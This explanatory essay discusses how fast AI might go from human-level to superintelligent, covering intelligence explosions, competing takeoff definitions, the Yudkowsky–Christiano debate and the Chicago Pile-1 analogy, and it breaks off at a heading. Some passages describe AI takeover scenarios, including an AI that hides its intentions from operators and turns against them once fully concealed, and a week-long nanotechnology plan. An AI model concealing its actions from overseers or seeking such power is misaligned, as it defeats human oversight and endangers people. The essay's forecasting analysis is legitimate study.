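# Fast or slow AI takeoff: does the speed of AI research determine the speed of what it produces?

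## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about whether that period would last days, years or generations. Much of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems can do some of the work of building better AI systems, which can then do more of it.

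People have worked on AI since the 1950s, and for most of that time progress was slow. Some take this as a sign that an AI that improved itself would also advance slowly. Others hold that the pace at which people search for a working method is weak evidence of how fast the method will run once they find it.

The length of takeoff matters because people would have to respond during it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a loop of this kind would probably speed up AI development relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to react. It would also widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, similarly argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading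 country could probably impose its will on all the others.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. His argument gives a reason to expect better machines but not a rate of improvement, so the second machine might follow the first by an afternoon or by twenty years.

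An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, together with software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the long computation that adjusts those numbers step by step until the outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work. Compute is the computing power used for training, inference and experiments.

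Suppose a company has a model that writes good software. Its engineers ask the model for ideas on how to train a better one. The model writes code for the most promising ideas, tries them in small experiments and reports which ones helped. The company then trains a successor, and the old model tests it for faults. The engineers repeat the process with the new model. If it is a better researcher, the next round may go faster or bring a larger gain.

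This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do part or all of the work of building more capable AI systems. The word "self" is a little misleading, since the company in the example builds a new model each time and leaves the old one unchanged. Ord uses the term both for this and for a system that changes itself, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which each round speeds up the next enough for ability to rise very rapidly.

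In the inclusive sense, the loop already partly exists. Ord's examples include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks, AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and AI that writes code for new AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) describes how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

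A positive feedback loop can be very weak. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, which accompany a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, give an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its own employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This loop would take a very long time to have much effect.

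Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the work of outsiders. A system that reaches human-level ability has not necessarily reached crossover, since one more researcher of human ability adds little to a large field.

Takeoff speed also depends on how long each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the example above, it runs from one model to its successor and includes the thinking, coding, experiments and training run. A cleverer model might do the thinking in minutes, but being cleverer would not by itself shorten a training run that keeps a data centre busy for two months.

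### Start, length and smoothness

"Fast" and "slow" can refer to when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, or whether AI ability rises smoothly or jumps. People who agree on one of these often disagree on another.

Forecasters call the time until some milestone, usually human-level AI, a "timeline". A person can have a short timeline and still expect a long takeoff. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon but expect it to change the physical world very gradually.

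The choice of milestone also affects the apparent length of takeoff. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many domains, at or above human level. A less demanding definition would be met earlier, so the same course of events would count as a longer takeoff. Cotra thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it, and so exaggerate the time between AGI and radical superintelligence.

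Length and smoothness are also easy to confuse. A discontinuity is a jump far above the previous trend, and researchers often measure it by how many years that trend would have taken to produce the same progress. A quantity that grows by 1 percent a day never jumps, but it is about 38 times as large after one year and more than 1,400 times as large after two. Its growth is continuous and very fast. A different technology might improve by one unit a year for twenty years, gain ten units overnight from a single invention, and then return to one unit a year. It has had a discontinuity worth ten years of progress, though its overall progress is slow.

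A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this case to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because each point is hardly higher than the one a millimetre away, though one still would not want to ski down it.

Whether a change counts as smooth also depends on what one measures. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed over how much this matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, granted that some part of any process is always continuous, but argued that the consequences need not be. He imagined an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing hostile, because they would catch it. A slightly later AI can hide everything, so it acts against them. A small increase in the ability to hide has completely changed the behaviour.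 Anyone who claims that takeoff will be smooth therefore has to say what they are measuring, because progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

### Bostrom's classes by duration

The best-known yardstick is the clock. Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence, and sorted the answers into three classes:

- slow: decades or centuries
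- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes to days

The classes matter to him because they determine which responses are feasible. A government can pass laws during a thirty-year takeoff, but during a three-day takeoff it could do little beyond carrying out plans it had already made.

Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Takeoffs of six months and five years are both moderate on Bostrom's scale, but on theirs the first is fast and the second slow. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects the definitions in use. Barnett wrote it because he had found that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant, when he pressed them, something quite different from what he had assumed.

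The length of a takeoff is hard to measure because neither its beginning nor its end is clearly defined. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The beginning is especially hard to place with current models, because a system can outperform most professionals at one task and fail at another that a child could do. Cotra makes a similar complaint about the end, saying it is hard to specify how "super" an intelligence must be without naming the feats it should be able to perform.

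The classes also leave out the shape of the curve and everything that happens before AI reaches human level. A two-year takeoff may consist of steady monthly gains, or of little progress for twenty-three months and very rapid progress in one. Weaker AI may have already transformed the world when takeoff begins, or the world may still look much like the present. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought people disagreed mainly about this last point, and he proposed a test to capture it.

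### Christiano's output-doubling test

Christiano's test uses world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, roughly the growth rate Christiano started from, doubling takes more than twenty-three years. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic boom. Under his test, takeoff is slow if growth passes through intermediate rates instead of jumping straight from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. He expected this intermediate stage because he thought somewhat worse AI would come before extremely powerful AI and would already be very valuable.

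A calculation modeled on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how quick a slow takeoff can be. The assumptions are that AI can perfectly replace human workers, that human output stays at 100 units a year, and that AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
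| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Over the four years before it, total output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of double. If human output grew by just 1 percent a year, total output would double in those four years, and this economy would then count as a slow takeoff. Yet for the first two years hardly anyone would notice AI in the growth figures, and three years later AI produces three times as much as all human workers together. AI output triples every year throughout, with no sudden jump.

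The label "slow takeoff" has caused confusion. Christiano argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems already matter. Yudkowsky objected that this is "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who expect slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Those words fit the test better because it concerns the order of two doublings and sets no date for either.

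A more serious objection is that AI might become extremely capable without affecting output at all. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI abruptly killed everyone, partly because regulation and slow institutions delay the use of inventions. He said that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because design time is no longer what delays vaccines. If he is right, world output would give little warning. The test also doesn't measure how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Output could first double over four years, and AI could still make that leap in a single weekend.

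In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This later measure includes the approach to human-level AI, which Bostrom's classes omit, and it counts what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it. Alexander reports Davidson's estimate of this period as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

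Cotra looks instead at physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly advances, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories and chip production as well as software, so the change is more gradual and shows in the physical world earlier, though it still takes only years.

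### Research speed and phenomenon speed

All these measures track AI while it improves, so they describe its phenomenon speed, which is how fast something proceeds once it works. The decades that people have spent on AI research instead reflect research speed, which is how fast researchers gain the knowledge needed to make something work.

Inventors spent years developing the friction match, trying mixtures that would not catch or that caught too easily, yet a finished match lights in about a second. Nobody could have calculated the lighting time from the development time, because development depended on what chemists knew, what they could afford and what they happened to try, while lighting depends on the chemicals in the match head. A technique can also be quick to learn but slow to produce results. A gardener can learn to graft a pear tree in an afternoon and then wait several years for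 fruit.

Yudkowsky applies the distinction to AI. Others resist doing so because an AI that works on its successor is doing AI research, whereas a burning match does no chemistry research. The AI's phenomenon speed is therefore partly a research speed, with machines replacing some or all of the people.

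## The argument that research speed does not fix the speed of the result

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people who expect a future AI to improve slowly because AI research has been slow are confusing the speed of the research with the speed of the AI it produces. He was answering sceptics who doubted Good's intelligence explosion because AI had a reputation for very slow progress. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

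### The argument step by step

His example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists took years to build but whose chain reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. In steps, the argument is:

1. AI research has progressed slowly.
2. The time people need to build something that works depends on the people: what they know, how fast they think, how much money they have and which ideas they happen to try.
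3. The speed of the thing once it works depends on its own elementary steps, such as a neutron striking a nucleus or a transistor switching.
4. Those elementary steps can be much faster than anything in a human brain.
5. Therefore, the slow progress of AI research is not evidence that an AI, once built, would be slow.

Yudkowsky compares expecting a working AI to be slow because research is slow to confusing a map with the territory. Slow research reflects what people know (the map), while the speed of a working AI is a property of the AI itself (the territory).

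Yudkowsky also had a separate reason for expecting an AI to be fast, recursive self-improvement. People learn, practise and build on each other's discoveries, but they have never redesigned the brain that makes those discoveries, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite the code it uses to improve itself. Yudkowsky thought there might be a threshold beyond which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, much as a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself beyond a certain point.

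### What follows from it

The five steps remove a reason to expect a slow takeoff, but they don't give a reason to expect a fast one. Plant breeders have worked for decades on chestnut trees that resist blight, and each tree still takes years to grow. Research on the friction match was also slow, yet a match lights almost instantly, so knowing only that research was slow doesn't let us predict how fast its result will be.

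Yudkowsky believed that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he admitted that he could not calculate this from any confirmed theory, and he declined to give narrow estimates. He also had a reason for assuming sharp jumps that does not depend on how likely they are. A safety plan that can cope with a sudden jump will probably still be useful if AI improves slowly, but a plan that relies on years of observation fails if AI improves in a week. This is a good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

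People often told him that nobody needed to work on the safety of advanced AI until it existed. He replied that the safety research would take years, and that slow progress so far did not guarantee years of warning. This reply depends only on the modest conclusion in step 5.

Two of Yudkowsky's other reasons for expecting a jump do not require the AI to improve itself. One is that a promising prototype might attract $100 million, which its makers could spend on a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI anywhere near a thousand times as intelligent, but he had no way to work out how large the gain would be.

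The other reason is that people tend to put a village idiot at one end of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the other, although the two are close together compared with the distance from a mouse to a human. An AI that advanced steadily would seem stupid for a long time and might then pass through the whole human range in a month. Yudkowsky expected the advance to accelerate, but even steady progress from research at an ordinary pace could take people by surprise.

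The argument is weakest where it assumes that the speed of research and the speed of the resulting phenomenon have separate causes. They do for a match, but for AI the same obstacle could slow both. If nobody can think of the next improvement before seeing how the last one turned out, that limits AI researchers as well as human ones.

### The objection that research is the phenomenon

An AI that builds its successor has to find out what works, whereas a neutron can split a nucleus without any research. Like human researchers, the AI has to try changes, discard the ones that fail and wait for training runs. Past AI research is therefore an imperfect record of how long this kind of work takes.

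Several writers have made parts of this objection. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI progress accelerates from twice to a hundred times the human pace within a few years. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* stresses that these multiples include the time needed for experiments and training as well as for writing code. At a hundred times the human pace, a project that now takes a year, including training runs, would have to be finished in less than four days.

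Another version of the argument is that an AI may find little room for improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that human programmers such as John Carmack, who wrote the graphics software for the game *Doom*, quickly got close to the best possible performance from each new generation of hardware. If human programmers have already found most of the available gains, an AI that rewrites its own software will soon run out of them. But the example is only loosely comparable to AI research. A graphics programmer can see within seconds whether a change makes a game run faster, while someone who changes how a large model learns may need weeks to find out whether it helps. Many good changes may therefore remain untried.

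Yudkowsky answered the general objection in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He said that humans have no experience of this kind of research, because they cannot read their own source code, copy themselves, or experiment on the copies. An AI could do all of this and think at machine speed. He accepted that self-improvement is research, but denied that decades of human research are a fair sample of what an AI's research would be like.

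How much these advantages help depends on the kind of AI. In 2006, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own code. A current model gets most of its ability from its training run, so a change to the training program has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Other changes, such as better instructions or tools for the model, are much quicker to test. A company could therefore have one feedback loop that takes an hour and another that takes half a year, and the gains from the first might run out before the second finishes one round.

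Copies of an AI are most useful for dealing with dead ends. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A team that tests one idea at a time would need five and a half months on average to find the good one. Ten copies of an AI could test all ten in the first month, provided they had ten times as much computing power. The dead ends would still use computing power, but they would delay the result much less.

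The answer also depends on what "speed" means. An AI could think fast without improving fast, or improve fast without being able to change the physical world fast.

### How fast an AI thinks

Yudkowsky based his estimate of how fast a mind could think on the slowness of the brain. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and nerve signals travel at no more than 150 metres a second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. The brain also uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its operations. He concluded that a brain of the same size and temperature could in principle run a million times faster, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. This is a claim about what physics allows, and such a machine might still be far beyond anyone's ability to build.

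Running a mind faster doesn't necessarily make it think better. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who wondered whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. The speed argument therefore works best for an AI that is already about as good at research as a person, but faster.

An AI that thinks much faster than people could make rapid progress by the calendar while progressing slowly in its own working time, which means the time the same thinking would take at human speed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses this distinction to reconcile the claim that new ideas come in sequence, because each depends on understanding the results of the one before, with the claim that AI research could become very fast. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person can do ten years of thinking in about five weeks. In those weeks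 it may go through the same chain of ideas as a human team would in ten years and make as many mistakes, in which case its progress in working time would be no faster than ours.

Ten years of research would leave behind ten years' worth of notes, failed experiments and intermediate models, any of which might contain a warning. Liang expects warning signs, because an AI cannot skip steps in the chain. But people would have only five weeks to notice them and intervene. They could use other AI systems to read the notes, but would then have to decide whether to trust the results.

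Liang also distinguishes faster thinking from more thinkers. His starting point is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about tasks that can only partly be shared out. If a fraction *s* of a task has to happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish about 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast. Liang applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. If about 90 percent of scientific work is routine and the rest is a chain of new ideas, extra copies of the AI can at best fit the century into ten years.

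The limit holds only while each thinker works at the same speed. Adding copies does not shorten the chain of ideas, but a faster thinker gets through it sooner.

Liang assumes without testing that insight is sequential, so his model is better at showing what would follow from a sequential bottleneck than at showing that AI research has one. The model describes people directing AI systems, and he says it does not cover an AI that pursues its own goals. He thinks the model is most likely to fail if AI systems learn to learn while they work, because they would then need less and less help as a task went on.

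### How fast an AI improves

Even an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person may have to wait for a computation to finish. Suppose a company spends nine months of each year reading, arguing and writing code, and three months waiting for training runs. An AI that did the first part a hundred times as fast would finish it in less than three days, but the training runs would still take three months. The year's work would go about 3.9 times as fast, and no further gain in thinking speed could raise this above 4.

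The AI could keep working while it waits. At a hundred times human speed, three months would give it the equivalent of 25 years of working time. It could use that time to learn more from the last experiment or to plan later experiments so well that it needs fewer of them. How much this helps depends on how far thought can replace experiment, and AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it.

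The waiting matters even more when improvements build on one another. In 1996, Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument for runaway speed, in which computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

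The argument assumes that all of the work speeds up. Suppose instead that manufacturing and testing the new chips takes six months of each round and never gets faster.

| Doubling | Time if all the work speeds up | Time if six months of each round stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 8.3 months |
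| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |

With the fixed part, each doubling takes a little less time than the last but never less than six months, which rules out the infinite speed of the first version. But the computers eventually double in speed about every six months instead of every two years. Even if the objection is right, it only limits the speed of improvement, and that limit may be well above the old pace.

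Faster chips and better methods would shorten a training run, so it is not quite like the fixed six months. A company could instead use them to train a larger model in the same time. The generation time would then stay the same, and the gain in each round would be larger.

A remaining question is whether successive improvements get harder to find. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of a book disagreeing about the growth of self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky treated the question as open in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The post *New report* introduces the issue as what returns an AI gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and whether the process will "die out or blow up". The 2006 argument does not resolve this question, because however fast transistors switch, the process will still slow down if each improvement makes the next one a hundred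 times harder to find.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Christiano agrees that AI will one day do AI research and that progress will then be very fast. In the 2021 exchange, he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen before that.

Christiano expects people to build and use AI that is mediocre at improving AI before they build AI that is great at it. At some point, people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people could alone. He suggested that the speed might double again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year. So his gradual takeoff could also end very abruptly, though people would see research speeding up first.

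Christiano's main reason was an argument about the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. Suppose people working alone double AI's abilities in about a year. AI systems at first add a little to their work, then a tenth as much as the people do, then half as much. When AI systems overtake the people, they are about as productive as the people are, so AI should still take something like a year to double in ability. He asked why AI should instead overtake people only once it can double its ability in ten seconds.

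This is a serious challenge to the 2006 argument. If Christiano is right, the slow research of the 1970s is no evidence of how fast takeoff will be, but the pace of research just before AI takes over the work is good evidence of the pace just after. A nuclear reactor has no such handover, because physicists never carried out any part of the chain reaction themselves.

Yudkowsky replied that a loop with a threshold doesn't behave this way. A small difference in ability can separate a loop that fades out from one that grows, so it matters little that a slightly worse AI came first. The worse AI might come five years earlier, as Christiano's argument requires, but it might also come only a month or an hour earlier. When Christiano compared the handover to the moment when human culture became faster than biological evolution, Yudkowsky asked when in human prehistory the two had been equally fast.

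Yudkowsky also disputed the assumption that nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect. He said that Bitcoin had no predecessor a year earlier that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. This extended his claim that continuity in some underlying quantity does not prevent abrupt consequences. To show how this might happen with AI, he described a company that uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, including some that build smaller AIs. The company has the next version work on its own design, is impressed by the result and gives it ten times as much computing power. He offered this scenario as a counterexample to Christiano's reasoning and said it was only one of many possibilities.

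Christiano partly answered the argument about a sudden tenfold increase. He agreed that progress can be very quick in a field where nobody has spent much money yet. But he expected that by the time AI could improve itself, companies would have invested trillions of dollars in AI research and would already be spending about as much as they could. It would then be hard for a laboratory to get far ahead just by taking the problem seriously.

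The two also had trouble agreeing on what it would mean for AI research to go twice as fast. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that helps design a chip, which lets researchers finish a paper in one month instead of two. He asked whether this would count, and what would happen if the journal's editors were as slow as ever. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including all the delays in practice. Yudkowsky replied that if one human gatekeeper held everything up, output might never double, even if the AI had become extremely capable. Christiano accepted that his prediction would then be wrong.

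Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day that changed. A legal ban or a company's fear of leaks could cause such a delay. The AI would keep improving in the meantime, and its effect on research would arrive all at once. His gradual takeoff therefore depends on people putting each new system to work fairly promptly, as well as on the technology improving smoothly.

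Later events bear on one forecast from the exchange. OpenAI had recently released Codex, a model that writes code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano thought it was still practically useless. Christiano expected a series of slightly better coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Coding assistants have kept improving, and Liang describes substantial gains between the tools of early 2025 and those of early 2026. This fits Christiano's picture of the period before takeoff, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who also expected useful systems to come first. Yudkowsky said he was more confident in his predictions about AI well above the level of its early, erratic stages. Until AI reaches something like that level, he and Christiano predict much the same things.

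### How fast an AI could change the physical world

A very intelligent AI would still need laboratories, factories and deliveries. Many people find this reassuring because it seems to limit the AI to the speed of the people and machines that carry out its instructions. Yudkowsky replied that no law of nature requires physical work to be that slow. Molecules interact in far less than a billionth of a second, and the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular-scale manipulators that would perform more than a million mechanical operations a second.

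Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He thought an AI would do the same and look for what he called "rapid infrastructure", tools that can change the physical world on a large scale at something like the AI's own speed. His main candidate was molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things from individual atoms and can copy themselves.

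Yudkowsky sketched one way an AI might develop nanotechnology in about a week. An AI that could work out how proteins fold would use courier services and simple protein machinery. He supposed that the AI would find a better plan than his, since a mind a million times as fast as a human one would have more than 19,000 years of working time in that week. Once it had nanotechnology, later events would happen at the AI's speed.

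The plan's weak point is physical testing. The AI would have 19,000 years to think, but with only one week for deliveries it might see the results of just one or two experiments. If the first protein machine does not work, the AI has to wait for another delivery. The plan takes a week only if the AI can predict almost perfectly how a new kind of machine will behave before anyone has built one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had merely thought up the whole scenario.

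The protein-folding step has partly come true. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, but had not yet had much effect on the world. This does not test his scenario, because AlphaFold 2 does one job and does not make plans. But it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the later steps.

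Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that AI would quite plausibly improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But it criticizes people for then predicting spectacular inventions within a few years, such as nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere (a vast structure of solar collectors around a star). It argues that they have thought hard about how capable the AI would be but hardly at all about how difficult the inventions are. A nuclear weapon, for example, is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work.

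The essay discusses a prediction of Cotra's and does not mention Yudkowsky's scenario, but one can apply its proposed procedure to both. Researchers first choose a specific technology and define it exactly. They then state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast the copies think and what machines they control. Finally, they estimate how long it would take those AIs to develop the technology, or what resources the AIs would need.

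Yudkowsky does fairly well on the first two steps. He describes molecular manipulators with a stated speed and an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person. For the last step, he only guesses one week, and he doesn't estimate how many experiments would fail or say what equipment the AI would need.

This kind of analysis can also give a fast answer. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers. He found that its capacity could double in weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times as large after a year. But his estimate assumes the robots already exist, so it leaves out the time needed to develop and build the first ones.

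People have sometimes worked out what a technology could do long before it existed. In 1903, the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets with liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky had worked out what was possible, but not how long it would take to build. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that such forecasting might look much worse if failures were included.

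It also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. One can start by considering a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion more intelligent AIs could too. If they could not, the attempt would show which further abilities are needed. The method can therefore give an upper limit on the time needed, but it cannot show how much sooner a superintelligence might succeed.

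Some researchers expect physical technology to advance much faster than it does today, but don't expect nanotechnology in a week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. The amount of compression would vary by technology, because an engineer can test a new program almost at once but needs months to test a new battery. Liang notes that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years.

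## The comparison with nuclear chain reactions

Yudkowsky's example of slow research producing a fast result was Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. Its builders recorded their measurements, so we can work out what set the speed of the reaction and ask whether a self-improving AI would have anything similar.

### From Rutherford to Chicago

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Yudkowsky notes that physicists then needed weeks of hard work to split a handful of nuclei. The same year, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*). Neutrons are uncharged particles in the nucleus. If a neutron split a nucleus and the fragments released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei without anyone's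 help.

Szilard did not yet know of a material that would do this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, less than four years before the first reactor ran, according to a textbook from Macmillan Learning. From 1939, Enrico Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University built experimental piles to measure the neutrons that fission released (Nuclear Museum, *Chicago Pile-1*, 2016). The work moved to Chicago in February 1942, and the team built the first reactor there in October and November.

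Fermi (1952) wrote in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the greatest single difficulty was probably getting enough very pure graphite and uranium. Impurities absorb neutrons and stop the chain. His team also had to machine 40,000 graphite bricks and drill 22,000 holes for the uranium. The time all this took was unrelated to how long a neutron takes to get from one nucleus to the next.

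### Why the pile needed 57 layers

A uranium atom usually releases two or three neutrons when it splits, but many of them cause no further fission because they escape from the pile or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily, k can be at most about 2.4.

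The Chicago team had a much smaller margin above 1. Fermi and his colleagues estimated that k would be 1.039 in an infinitely large pile of uranium oxide and their better graphite, and 1.032 with a less pure brand of graphite. A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface, so it had to be big enough to lose only a few percent of them.

If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions cause ninety more, those cause eighty-one, and the chain dies out after about a thousand fissions in all. But uranium atoms also split now and then of their own accord, which keeps starting new chains. A pile with k below 1 therefore settles at a steady level. The average number of fissions in a chain, counting the one that started it, is

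1 / (1 − k)

This is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At k = 1 the formula has no finite answer, and above 1 the reaction grows until something stops it.

Each new layer of bricks raised k slightly, because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

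| Layers | Foil count per minute | Radius squared divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | |

The fourteen layers from 15 to 29 added 179 counts a minute, while the three from 51 to 54 added 8,000. The counts alone showed an increasingly steep rise, but not where it would end. Fermi knew that if k were exactly 1 in an infinite pile, the count would rise with the square of the radius. He therefore divided the square of the radius by the count and watched the result fall towards zero. The trend pointed to a threshold at about layer 56 before the pile was that high.

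Yudkowsky suspected that AI self-improvement has a similar threshold. If it does, the makers of an AI could improve it gradually and still see a sudden change. In the nuclear case, the physicists added bricks slowly and steadily, but over about 1,155 generations of neutrons, a reaction with a k of 0.9994 halves, while one with a k of 1.0006 doubles.

### The run on 2 December 1942

The team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December. Rods and strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1. The next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out in stages. At each stage he correctly predicted where the pen on the chart recorder would level off. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod dropped into the pile, although k was still below 1, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

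In the afternoon, Fermi asked for the control rod to come out another foot and said that this time the recorder's pen would keep climbing. The pile passed the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction at 3:25 p.m., and Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later, according to the American Physical Society.

In the usual account, the reaction doubled every two minutes, which would allow fourteen doublings in 28 minutes, or an increase of about 16,000 times. But Fermi wrote in his report that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. That term normally means the time to grow by a factor of 2.72, which would make the doubling time about 83 seconds. Later writers may have mistaken the relaxation time for the doubling time, or the last rod may still have been partly in the pile that day, which would have slowed the growth.

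The figure of 16,000 is also doubtful. The pile reached about half a watt, according to the Nuclear Museum. By Fermi's formula for converting foil counts into power, that is only about 175 times the level he had measured at 54 layers, so the reaction probably did not double fourteen times. On any of these figures, the reaction still took a minute or more to double, which was slow enough for people to keep up with.

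Just past the threshold, the reaction grew slowly. When one of the control rods was a centimetre beyond the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Fermi found that an operator could hold the pile at a constant level by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure. A reaction grows whenever k is above 1, but how fast it grows depends on how far k is above 1 and on the time between generations of neutrons.

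### Prompt and delayed neutrons

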